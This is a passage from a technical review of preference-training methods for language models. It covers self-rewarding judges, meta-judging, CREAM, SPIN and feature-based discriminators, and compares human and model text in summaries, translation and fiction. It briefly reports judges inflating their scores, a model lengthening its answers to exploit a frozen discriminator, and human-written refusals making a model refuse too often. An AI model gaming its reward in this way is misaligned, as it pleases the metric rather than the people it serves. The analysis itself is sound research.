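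Yuan and colleagues first used this prompt unchanged with a model trained only on the 3,200 human answers, and the model ordered 26.6% of answer pairs the way people had. They then rewrote the five categories as five cumulative points, which raised the figure to 65.1%. They kept an instruction to use web search, which their model could not do. They also kept the requirement about the assistant's perspective, which made a test of whether a text suits a particular role part of a general score for quality.

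Models did not apply the limit strictly. Li and colleagues report that 195,043 of their web passages, or 39%, scored 4 or higher under the original prompt, although people had written all of them. Many of the human answers from Open Assistant also got a 4 under the new prompt, but the volunteers who wrote them had been writing in the role of an assistant. The wording shows the direction of the prompt's bias, but not how many points a typical human text loses. Scoring the same human texts with and without the two phrases would measure that loss directly.

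Within the loop, the judge compares only the model's own four answers, and the prompt leads it to favour the one that sounds most like an assistant. If a developer used the same prompt to compare a human reference with a model's answer, the reference could rank lower because of its voice alone. Sceptics usually have to infer a judge's preference for machine text from its verdicts, but here the preference is in the instructions. Whether judges also favour familiar text or their own output without such instructions is a separate question.

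### Training the judge as well

The original loop trains a model on its answers but never on its judgments. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests that this may be why the gains level off, and adds a third role, the meta-judge, which compares judgments. The same model plays all three roles.

For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and judges each one 11 times. The answers' average scores determine which ones form a preference pair, as before. The model then acts as a meta-judge for the answer whose scores varied most, comparing its judgments two at a time, in both orders. An Elo calculation, the method used to rate chess players, turns these comparisons into a ranking. The best and worst judgments become a second kind of preference pair, which trains the model to judge. The meta-judge uses the same five-point rules, so a judgment can win by enforcing the assistant requirement more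 faithfully.

After four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate was 39.44%, about four points higher than without the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the score was 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary self-rewarding with the length rule.

Meta-training had mixed effects on the judge. The meta-trained judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of ordinary answer pairs, compared with 53.0% for the judge without this training (guessing would give 50%). On pairs of the best and worst of seven answers, the kind the loop uses for training, both judges agreed with GPT-4 about 64% of the time by the fourth round, though the meta-trained judge had been ahead in earlier rounds. Its agreement with human rankings also rose at first, but the gain did not last.

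Training the judge also biased it toward high scores. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge at first preferred the higher score 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. The judge's average score for the same set of answers rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. As scores approach the maximum, they distinguish less between good and bad answers. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two of the four rounds, and report that the meta-judge's preference for whichever judgment came first hindered further progress.

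Smaller models can have this problem from the start. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, applied the scoring method to Mistral-7B with about 60,000 prompts, and around 80% of the answers got a 4. They dropped the judge and instead asked the model for one answer worth 10 out of 10 and another worth a lower score, always labelling the first as chosen. The lower score was 3 in the first round, 5 in the second and 9 in the third, so that the pairs became harder to tell apart. One of their models reached a length-adjusted win rate of 34.5%. But they had first trained their models on existing preference data, so some outside judgment was already built in. The label also depends on the request rather than the text, and no step in the loop tests whether the chosen answer is better.

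### Agreement as a check

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) attribute the failures of self-rewarding to overconfident labels. When two answers are about equally good, the method still labels one as better, and the next round of training builds on that arbitrary choice. They tested this on Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with around 7 billion parameters each. Models of that size judge poorly when prompted for scores, so the researchers instead scored each answer by how much training had raised its log-probability compared with the starting model, which is the quantity used inside the DPO loss.

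Two rounds of plain self-rewarding reduced Llama-2's average score on five reasoning and mathematics benchmarks from 49.35 to 40.08. When an external reward model graded the answers instead, with help from the benchmarks' answer labels, the score rose to 59.35. Llama-2 could therefore produce answers worth learning from, but it failed to choose well among them.

CREAM adds a check between rounds. The current model and the previous one each rank the same five answers, and the method counts how many of the ten possible pairs they put in the same order. Averaged over all prompts, the share of matching pairs is the consistency rate $C$. Training then uses each preference pair in both directions:

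$$L = C \cdot L_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) + (1 - C) \cdot L_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)$$

If $m$ is the DPO margin, the loss for one pair is $-C \log \sigma(m) - (1-C)\log \sigma(-m)$, which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = C$. If the rankings match on eight pairs out of ten, $C$ is 0.8, and the loss rises once the implied preference exceeds 0.8. If $C$ is 0.5, the agreement expected from random rankings, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so training on the pair favors neither answer. The plain DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

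In plain self-rewarding on Llama-3, the consistency rate between the first two models was 0.39, worse than random. With CREAM it was 0.73, and 0.92 a round later. Llama-3's benchmark score also rose from 80.24 to 83.37 with CREAM, compared with 80.71 for plain self-rewarding, and Llama-2's ended at 50.51 instead of 40.08.

The method warrants caution for two reasons. It applies one average rate to every pair in a round, so it slows all training instead of singling out the doubtful pairs. Two successive models can also agree because they share a mistake, or just because the slowed training has kept them similar. Ranking accuracy stayed at or below 70%.

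Zhou and colleagues compared two reward signals from the same model, its answers to a judging prompt and the DPO quantity that CREAM uses. In Mistral-7B the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, roughly the rate expected by chance. Their method, self-consistent internal rewards, adds a penalty for disagreement and trains only on pairs where the signals agree. Over three rounds, it raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate from 10.81% to 24.92%, compared with 15.91% using an external reward model and 10.74% using plain self-rewarding.

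Agreement between the two internal judges filters out random errors better than errors they share. Both can favour long answers, so the researchers also subtracted a penalty for length. When they left the penalty out of the final round, answers became longer and the adjusted win rate fell to 23.44%.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current self-improvement consistently saturates and that models' checks on their own work are fragile. The experiments with smaller models fit that conclusion when no check is added. But better labels allowed the same models to continue improving, so the saturation point can move.

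### Grading one step at a time

Mathematics is a natural place to try to fix self-rewarding, because the method had failed there and answers can be checked. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a single score for a long solution is too crude. When GPT-4o scored whole solutions, it agreed with human evaluators 32% of the time. When it compared two next steps, it agreed 88% of the time. Part of that gap arises because chance agreement is more likely with two options than with a range of scores.

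In this method, the model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares them with one another. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. The solution then continues from the chosen step, and DPO trains the model on the pairs of chosen and rejected steps.

When Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model specialized in mathematics, judged its own solutions step by step, its average over six benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 60.6% in three rounds of self-rewarding. When it scored whole solutions, the average rose from 57.1% to 58.7% and then fell to 55.8%. The stepwise improvement is less solid than the averages suggest, because about four-fifths of it came from two small competition tests, where the scores correspond to three more correct answers out of 30 and five more out of 40. On the other four benchmarks, the gains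 were between 0.8 and 2.3 points.

The judge's skill in this experiment came from outside sources. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the judging examples, and the researchers kept those that agreed with a reward model trained on PRM800k, a dataset of labels for individual reasoning steps. The judge's accuracy on 500 test pairs was 95.6% both before and after the self-rewarding rounds. Since the model improved at mathematics but not at judging, the experiment is evidence that a good initial judge is valuable, not that the judge improves with the model.

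### Probability as the reward

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer mathematical guarantees for iterated self-rewarding. They replace the scoring prompt with a simpler reward, the log-probability that the current model $\pi_t$ assigns to an answer:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

By definition, this reward gives lower scores to text that the model assigns low probability. In the earlier hypothetical pair, the human reference would score 50 points lower than the model's output, regardless of either text's content. The theory covers only answers sampled from the model, but the reward penalizes those too when their wording is unusual. CREAM's reward, by contrast, subtracts the starting model's log-probability, so it measures only what training has changed.

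The formula behind DPO multiplies the old probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. When the reward is the log of those same probabilities, the result is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. For a prompt with three possible answers, this gives:

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
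|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 50% | 65.8% | 86.6% |
| Answer B | 30% | 23.7% | 11.2% |
| Answer C | 20% | 10.5% | 2.2% |

The model becomes more confident in the answer it already favoured, and the order of the answers never changes. If C was the best answer, its probability falls almost to zero.

The main theorem is about that confidence. Let $y_T^*$ be the model's own most probable answer after $T$ rounds, with $n$ training pairs in each round. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and with high probability over the training data,

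$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \quad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the model gives its most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. On the right, $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its most likely answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The quantity $\kappa_0$ measures the starting model's uncertainty as the average of one divided by the probability of its most likely answer. If that probability is 1% on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 100.

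Fu and colleagues emphasize that $B_T$, the term with $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with more rounds. They also prove that a single round can fail badly when the starting model is very unsure, and conclude that iteration overcomes a poor start. But their definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. $B_T$ is therefore never larger than $A$, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. As stated, the theorem gives little support to their conclusion about iteration.

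It does not guarantee quality either, because nothing in the formula represents truth, usefulness or human preference. A model that is certain of a wrong answer satisfies the formula perfectly. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim at an external preference. The theorem also does not cover the scoring prompt that Yuan and colleagues used, so it cannot directly explain their results.

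To link confidence to quality, the theory must also assume that the answers a model finds more probable are better. Fu and colleagues cite experiments on reasoning tasks in which log-probability worked better as a reward than trained reward models did. The assumption is plausible where many lines of reasoning lead to one correct answer, but much less certain for prose, where good human writing often departs from the most likely words.

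## The case for keeping human text as the preferred answer

Unlike the methods described so far, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) does not need a way to score answers, such as a metric, an AI judge or the model's own probabilities. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start from a model that has already been through SFT. For every prompt, they treat the dataset's answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected.

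Proponents of keeping human text as the preferred answer argue that even after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model's answers are worse than the dataset's, and that more SFT on the same data does not close the gap. SFT trains a model only on good answers, whereas a preference pair also includes the model's own answer, so the model can learn what it currently gets wrong. Always preferring the human text also keeps a judge's taste out of the labels, because no judge compares the texts.

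### A game against the last version

SPIN treats training as a game between the new model and the previous one, $\pi_t$. The new model's task is to tell the dataset's answer $y$ from the old model's answer $y'$. It does this with a scoring function $f$ that should be high for $y$ and low for $y'$:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big]$$

The opponent's task is to write answers that score well on $f$ without drifting far from $\pi_t$, with $\lambda$ as the price of drifting. As in DPO, the best solution multiplies the old probabilities by $e^{f/\lambda}$ and rescales them. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict $f$ to the form $\lambda \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$. With that choice, the model that best tells the texts apart is also the best opponent for the next round, and a single loss covers both steps:

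$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, but each label depends on the text's source, and each round uses new rejected answers and a new starting model.

### Where training can stop

By the main theorem, training stops changing the model only when the model's distribution matches the data. If they already match, $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so a pair with margin $m$ is as likely as its mirror image with margin $-m$. Because the loss curve is convex, the average loss of the two is at least the loss at a margin of zero, which is 0.69. The current model already has that loss, so no change can improve on it.

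Now suppose that the distributions differ. If the model moved all the way to the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, its loss would depend on $\lambda$, and the slope at $\lambda = 0$ would be

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})\big]$$

This is negative, so for a small enough $\lambda$ the move lowers the loss, which means the current model does not minimize it. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the data distribution exactly, and it applies to averages over unlimited data.

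The theorem does not show that repeated rounds reach the match. A second result gives the ideal outcome of one round:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the people who wrote the dataset would give the first 60% of the time and the model 50%. With $\lambda = 1$, one ideal round moves the model to exactly 60%. With $\lambda = 5$, it moves to 52%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it overshoots to 98%, and the next round would send it almost to zero. By this formula, the rounds converge only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Chen and colleagues cite the result as confirmation that SPIN converges, but they used 0.1 in every round except the last. Their training was short and used a low learning rate, so it presumably stopped far from the ideal minimum, which would explain why the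 model did not oscillate.

### What SPIN gained

Chen and colleagues started with Zephyr-7B-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B trained on the UltraChat200k dataset. They took 50,000 prompts and their answers from the same dataset. They tested on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and on MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores conversations out of 10.

| | Leaderboard average | MT-Bench |
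|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-SFT | 58.14 | 5.94 |
| + one more pass of SFT | 57.23 | – |
| + DPO on 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 | 61.31 | – |
| + SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 6.46 |
| + SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 6.65 |
| + SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 6.78 |
| + SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | – |

SPIN overtook DPO in its second round without any preference labels. None of the leaderboard's six benchmarks measures how well a model writes, and more than three-quarters of SPIN's gain came from two of them: grade-school mathematics (26.76 to 38.97) and TruthfulQA (43.73 to 54.90), which tests resistance to common falsehoods.

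Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached its limit. But they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one. Both adjustments reduce how much each round changes the model, so the plateau is weak evidence that the model had matched the data.

Later runs were less favourable. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, applied SPIN to the same starting model and tested it on ten benchmarks. The average rose from 38.56 to 41.14 in the third round, then fell to 40.62 by the fifth. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, started from plain Mistral-7B, and the average rose from 48.42 to a peak of 49.33 before falling to 48.57.

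Both papers attribute the problem to the loss itself. They argue that once the model's answers equal the dataset's, the loss becomes constant and any model minimizes it. That is true if the two texts in every pair are identical, but if only the distributions match, the symmetry argument above still applies and any change to the model raises the expected loss. The limited data is a more likely cause. When the distributions nearly match, the label on each pair is close to random, and a model trained on 50,000 such pairs can lower its training loss by memorizing the labels.

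A more concrete problem is that a model can learn to "prefer" a text in the sense of the loss and still be less likely to write it. *SPACE* reports that the log-probability of the dataset's answers fell during SPIN, and that the margin grew only because the log-probability of the model's own answers fell faster. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that in the second round, nearly half of the dataset answers had a higher reward than the model's answer but a lower probability.

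SPACE fixes this by scoring each text separately. With equal numbers of dataset answers and model answers, its loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(\Delta_c) - \log \sigma(-\Delta_r)$, where $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are the changes in the log-probability of the dataset's answer and the model's answer since the last round. The first term can fall only if the dataset's answer becomes more likely. The average reached 52.43 after five rounds. The 2026 method, T-SPIN, drops the starting model from the loss and adds a second comparison, in which the latest model's answer should beat the original model's. It reached 43.47, compared with 42.01 for SFT on four times as many answers.

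### The "human" answers came from ChatGPT

ChatGPT wrote the chosen answers that Chen and colleagues describe as human, though some of the prompts include web passages written by people. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how UltraChat, the source of these answers, was built by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one playing the user and the other the assistant. *ReSURE* (2025) also lists UltraChat as ChatGPT's work, in contrast to Open Assistant, which volunteers wrote. The SPIN paper mentions that the dialogues came from "OpenAI's Turbo APIs".

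The paper's examples make ChatGPT easy to recognize as the source of the "ground truth" answers. When the question is how commuters travel in Southampton, the "ground truth" opens with a disclaimer about having no access to current data. The model's first answer, which was rejected, gives precise percentages that look invented. After a round of training, the model also opens with a disclaimer and leaves out the percentages. But it picked up ChatGPT's phrasing more reliably than the caution behind it. In another example, about economic growth in Horsham, the model's answer after three rounds disclaims access to recent data and then quotes a growth forecast to a tenth of a percent.

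The experiments therefore show that a small model can improve by learning to prefer a stronger model's answers to its own. They provide almost no evidence about human text, and they are equally consistent with the rival view that the better text should be preferred, whoever wrote it. The SPACE and T-SPIN experiments used UltraChat too. The theorem still holds because it applies to any fixed dataset, but testing the claim about human text would require human-written answers, such as those in Open Assistant or Dolly.

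Evidence from preference pairs that favor human text is less encouraging. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, human-written refusals in such pairs made the model refuse too often, and CPO training has collapsed when the human reference was always preferred. Neither case used SPIN's repeated rounds of training.

### A fixed target is a ceiling

Even with real human answers, SPIN would have the limit that Xu and colleagues attribute to imitation, because it converges to the same point as SFT. Chen and colleagues concede that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling" and suggest a target that changes during training.

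Treating human text as the preferred answer limits the model to the quality of that text. This is not a problem on tasks where people still write better than the model, but it prevents the model from surpassing them. Defenders of human text can get around the limit by training the model on what good human answers have in common, without having it copy any of them, or by having people improve the model's drafts, so that the target improves as the model does.

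### Learning what human answers have in common

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a test of correctness with a collection of human examples. A second model, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a person wrote a text. The model in training receives that probability as its reward if its answer passes the test, and zero otherwise.

An ideal discriminator compares how often a feature $z$ appears in human answers, $\rho(z)$, and in the model's, $\pi(z)$:

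$$D(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}$$

If a feature is three times as common in the model's answers as in human ones, the reward is 0.25. If the frequencies match, the reward is 0.5 for every correct answer. The model therefore loses reward for overusing a feature, but not for departing from one particular human text. Because correctness depends on the test, the model is no longer trained to match human error rates.

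The clearest results are for repairing programs, where people had written the example fixes. VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as human ones. Training on the test alone gave similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced small edits that often failed to fix the bug.

Stories have no test of correctness, so Damani and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model using an AI judge that compared each of its stories with a human one from Reddit. A different judge, GPT-5.5, did the final evaluation. The model's win rate against the human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the first judge's verdicts alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. The model was still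 far below the human level by GPT-5.5's verdicts.

The choice of features matters. For stories, the discriminator took short descriptions of plot, style and tone as input. When it took the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated widely during training.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises a related objection to any rule that labels text by source. It argues that a judge trained with all expert text labeled good and all model text labeled bad learns to recognize style instead of sound reasoning. The paper's method also labels the model's own reasoning good when it reaches the expert's answer. The method therefore doesn't always prefer expert text, but it still uses the expert as the standard.

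Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the discriminator to eight named features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, so that a developer can see what it rewards. Despite the title, the "expert" answers in the main experiment came from GPT-5.1, as the paper acknowledges. It still offers a useful comparison with plain DPO in which the expert answer always wins. An AI judge compared each trained model with the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the percentages leave out ties:

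| Training on 4,000 expert answers | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% |
| DPO, expert always chosen | 46.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% |
| SFT, then the feature-based reward (PARED) | 85.8% |

Always choosing the expert answer gave no improvement on its own and at most a little after SFT. This fits the Index SLM result that a chosen answer is a poor target for DPO when it is far from what the model would write, and that running SFT first brings the model closer. PARED's advantage did not hold on a Gemma model, where maximizing the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after SFT won 75.9% of comparisons, against 61.8% for PARED.

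The experiment also shows how a fixed discriminator can fail. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the discriminator once and then froze it, the model learned to write longer answers because they scored higher. Average length grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the discriminator eventually rated the model's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own, but the win rate was only 58.1%. Retraining the discriminator on the model's latest answers kept the length near 648 tokens.

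### Human edits as the winner

An editor only has to see what is wrong with a draft and fix it, not write a better text from scratch. The draft and the edited version share their content and most of their wording, so the preference label gives more information about the changes than a comparison of two unrelated texts would.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited, and always treated the edited version as better. They trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs and quality scores for both versions. The best model identified the preferred text in 74.3% of cases, averaged over five datasets, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4o.

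Part of that score comes from recognizing machine text. On one dataset that pairs human writing with machine writing, the reward model scored 99.8%, but Pangram, a commercial AI detector not trained to judge quality, scored 100%. The reward model scored 67.3% on pairs of human texts and 51.0% on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots, which is about the same as guessing. The reward model does respond to smaller changes, though. When the researchers applied an expert's edits to a draft one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 points with each edit, on a scale from 1 to 10.

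In a further experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues added paragraphs by five award-winning authors to the training data and scored each one 10. The new reward model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models working from short prompts between 4.8 and 6.6. Part of this gap comes from the training data, because the added paragraphs were scored on authorship alone.

The stronger evidence comes from nine professional writers. For each of 100 machine drafts, a model trained on experts' edits produced 20 revisions, which a reward model scored. The reward model had not directly trained the writing model. The writers then ranked the draft, a random revision and the highest-scoring revision. The highest-scoring revision had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's scores on 66% of pairs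 overall. An individual writer's preferences matched them 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other and 80% when they were more than three points apart.

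## Whether people prefer the model's text to the human's

Ranking a model's output above a human reference matches readers' judgment only if readers prefer the model's text when they don't know the source of either. Researchers have tested this preference in summaries, translations, fiction and office work. The results vary widely and seem to depend largely on who wrote the human text and who judged the comparison.

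### Summaries by the people who wrote the posts

In the best-known early result, from Stiennon and colleagues, labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human references 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model about ten times larger that had only been through SFT to the references 43% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, the figure was about 65%, even after a correction for its longer summaries. Labelers gave 45% of that model's summaries a perfect overall score of 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the human references.

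The references were the Reddit posters' own summaries. Stiennon and colleagues kept only those with 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would vary less. They had labelers judge how well each summary conveyed the post to someone who could not read the post itself. The posters had a different task, since their readers could see the whole post.

In one example, a 20-year-old asks for advice about his first ever date and mentions that he had a girlfriend for three years without any actual dating. His summary starts "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which a stranger would take to mean that he had just left one. The model wrote "Going on my first ever date tomorrow". The model's version is better for someone who reads only the summary, but the poster's readers could also read his explanation in the post.

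The labelers also differed from ordinary readers because the researchers had trained them to apply the researchers' own criteria. Labelers and researchers agreed on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

For a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, labelers even preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human reference summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand. The human summaries in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) were harder to beat. GPT-3 won 19% of comparisons with them, and InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, won 35%. The paper's best new method won 51%, plus or minus five points.

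### Translations by professionals

Translation is a fairer test because paid professionals write the human references. The raters in the CPO study saw only machine translations, but at WMT, the yearly translation competition, annotators often score the human reference alongside the machine translations. In some years and languages they use a protocol called MQM, in which they mark each error and its severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score.

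*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects the MQM rankings for three years. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of six language pairs. The exception was Chinese to English in 2023, where the reference came 12th out of 16. In 2024, no human reference came first in any of the three pairs. The reference came second from Japanese to Chinese and eighth from English to Spanish, and the two references from English to German came sixth and ninth. The references also varied greatly in quality. Annotators found at least one error in 19% of the segments in the best case and 87% in the worst.

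*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader competition, with 15 language pairs that have a human translation. Every source text was an original rather than a translation, which avoids the problem with the into-English half of FLORES-200. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. For two pairs, they used MQM, where scores are negative and zero is best.

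| Language pair | Human translation | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged by professional translators or linguists** | | |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | −3.5 | −4.4 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | −1.9 | −2.5 (tie) |
| **Judged by selected crowd workers, or by university linguists, researchers and students** | | |
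| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |

Human translation finished in the top group in five of the six language pairs judged by professional translators or linguists, but in only one of the other nine. Expert judges may be more likely to favor human translation, but the pairs also differed in other ways. Different partners sponsored them and several agencies did the translating, so the pairs with better judges may also have had better translators. Models may also be weaker in Icelandic and Estonian than in Russian or German.

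The right-hand column also shows only the best of roughly 18 systems. The human translation outscored more than half of the machine systems in 13 of the 15 pairs. These annotators would usually disagree with a developer who ranked a mid-sized model's output above a professional translation, even in a language where the best model beats the human.

Kocmi and colleagues caution that the annotators' taste in style and wording may have influenced the results, and that agency translations do not get the editing that a published book or a sworn translation does. The human translations lost in both Czech-source pairs even though the translators had an advantage with spoken material. They corrected the automatic transcripts against the video before translating, while the systems had only the video and the uncorrected transcript.

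A researcher with translation experience rechecked the Serbian annotations and found that some nonexistent words had not been marked as errors, while some correct passages had. The researcher re-annotated 40 documents, also marking passages that departed from the source's wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Such passages made up about 4% of the words in the human translation, compared with about 3.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top system, and around 1% or less for GPT-4.1. In the new annotation overall, the human translation was still behind Gemini but about level with GPT-4.1, which had beaten it in the official results, so counting only errors had probably underrated the human translation.

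*Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirms earlier findings that crowd workers who rely on a reference tend to mark down human translations that diverge from it and to favour literal machine translations. A good human translation can therefore lose to a machine translation just because it rephrases the sentence.

In 2026, human translation ranked first again, at least on average. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recomputed the results from that year's WMT annotations. Translations that people had written from scratch came first whether the scores were averaged over passages or over documents. Machine translations that people had corrected came eighth when averaged over passages and second when averaged over documents.

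These averages are not directly comparable, because the human translations covered only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis. In three of those six (English to Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese), human translation had already won in 2025. The 2026 result is therefore weak evidence that human translators have regained the lead, but it is evidence against treating professional translations as generally inferior.

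Comparing model text with human text is becoming harder. For its 2026 task on automatic scoring, WMT (2026) announced that any references would be machine translations that people had post-edited or that software had selected. If training datasets adopt the same practice, more of their "human references" may be corrected machine drafts, and rejecting them will be weak evidence about human writing.

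### Fiction by trained writers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether models could match 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs. Each writer and model had to write an excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of a given award-winning author. The instructions described the author's style and the excerpt's content, and included 20 sample passages. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no deadline.

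In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then judged pairs of excerpts without being told which text came from a model. No writer judged a pair that included their own work. The study collected 10,920 judgments, half on which excerpt was better written and half on which was closer to the author's style.

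Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which make preferences look stronger than percentages do. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human excerpt. With only two options, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the first. If readers choose the AI excerpt 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the odds ratio is 16. The table gives the approximate percentage of choices that went to the AI excerpt. The percentages for fine-tuned models come from the paper, and those for prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios.

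| | Quality: trained writers | Quality: general readers | Style: trained writers | Style: general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

With prompted models, trained writers would usually have rejected the AI excerpt on writing quality, while general readers would more often have rejected the human one. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another about quality. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. With so little agreement, the general readers' modest average preference is a poor guide to any single pair.

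After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the AI excerpts. The trained writers' preference for the AI excerpts on quality was modest, with a 95% confidence interval that corresponds to roughly 52% to 63% of choices. This result is based on only 30 AI excerpts, each paired with three human ones.

The fine-tuned models learned by imitation, so this result gives less support for ranking model text above human text than it seems to. The researchers used ordinary SFT on published books, with no preference pairs and no rejected human text. The result therefore suggests that human writing can be an excellent training target if it is good enough. The study also compared a model trained on an author's complete works with a writer who had only 20 samples and was imitating someone else's voice. Readers never compared the model's excerpt with the real author's.

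The prompted models date from 2024, and the trained writers might rate newer ones higher. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in which a slight majority (54%) of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones.

### What readers do with the author's name

All judgments in that experiment were blind, and Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether people would still prefer the AI text if they knew AI had written it. More recent reporting suggests that they might not. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, describes research in which readers struggled to tell AI stories from human ones and often rated the AI stories higher, until they learned who had written them. dpa (2026) describes a similar effect in research published by Cambridge University Press, in which people liked AI writing if they thought a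 person wrote it.

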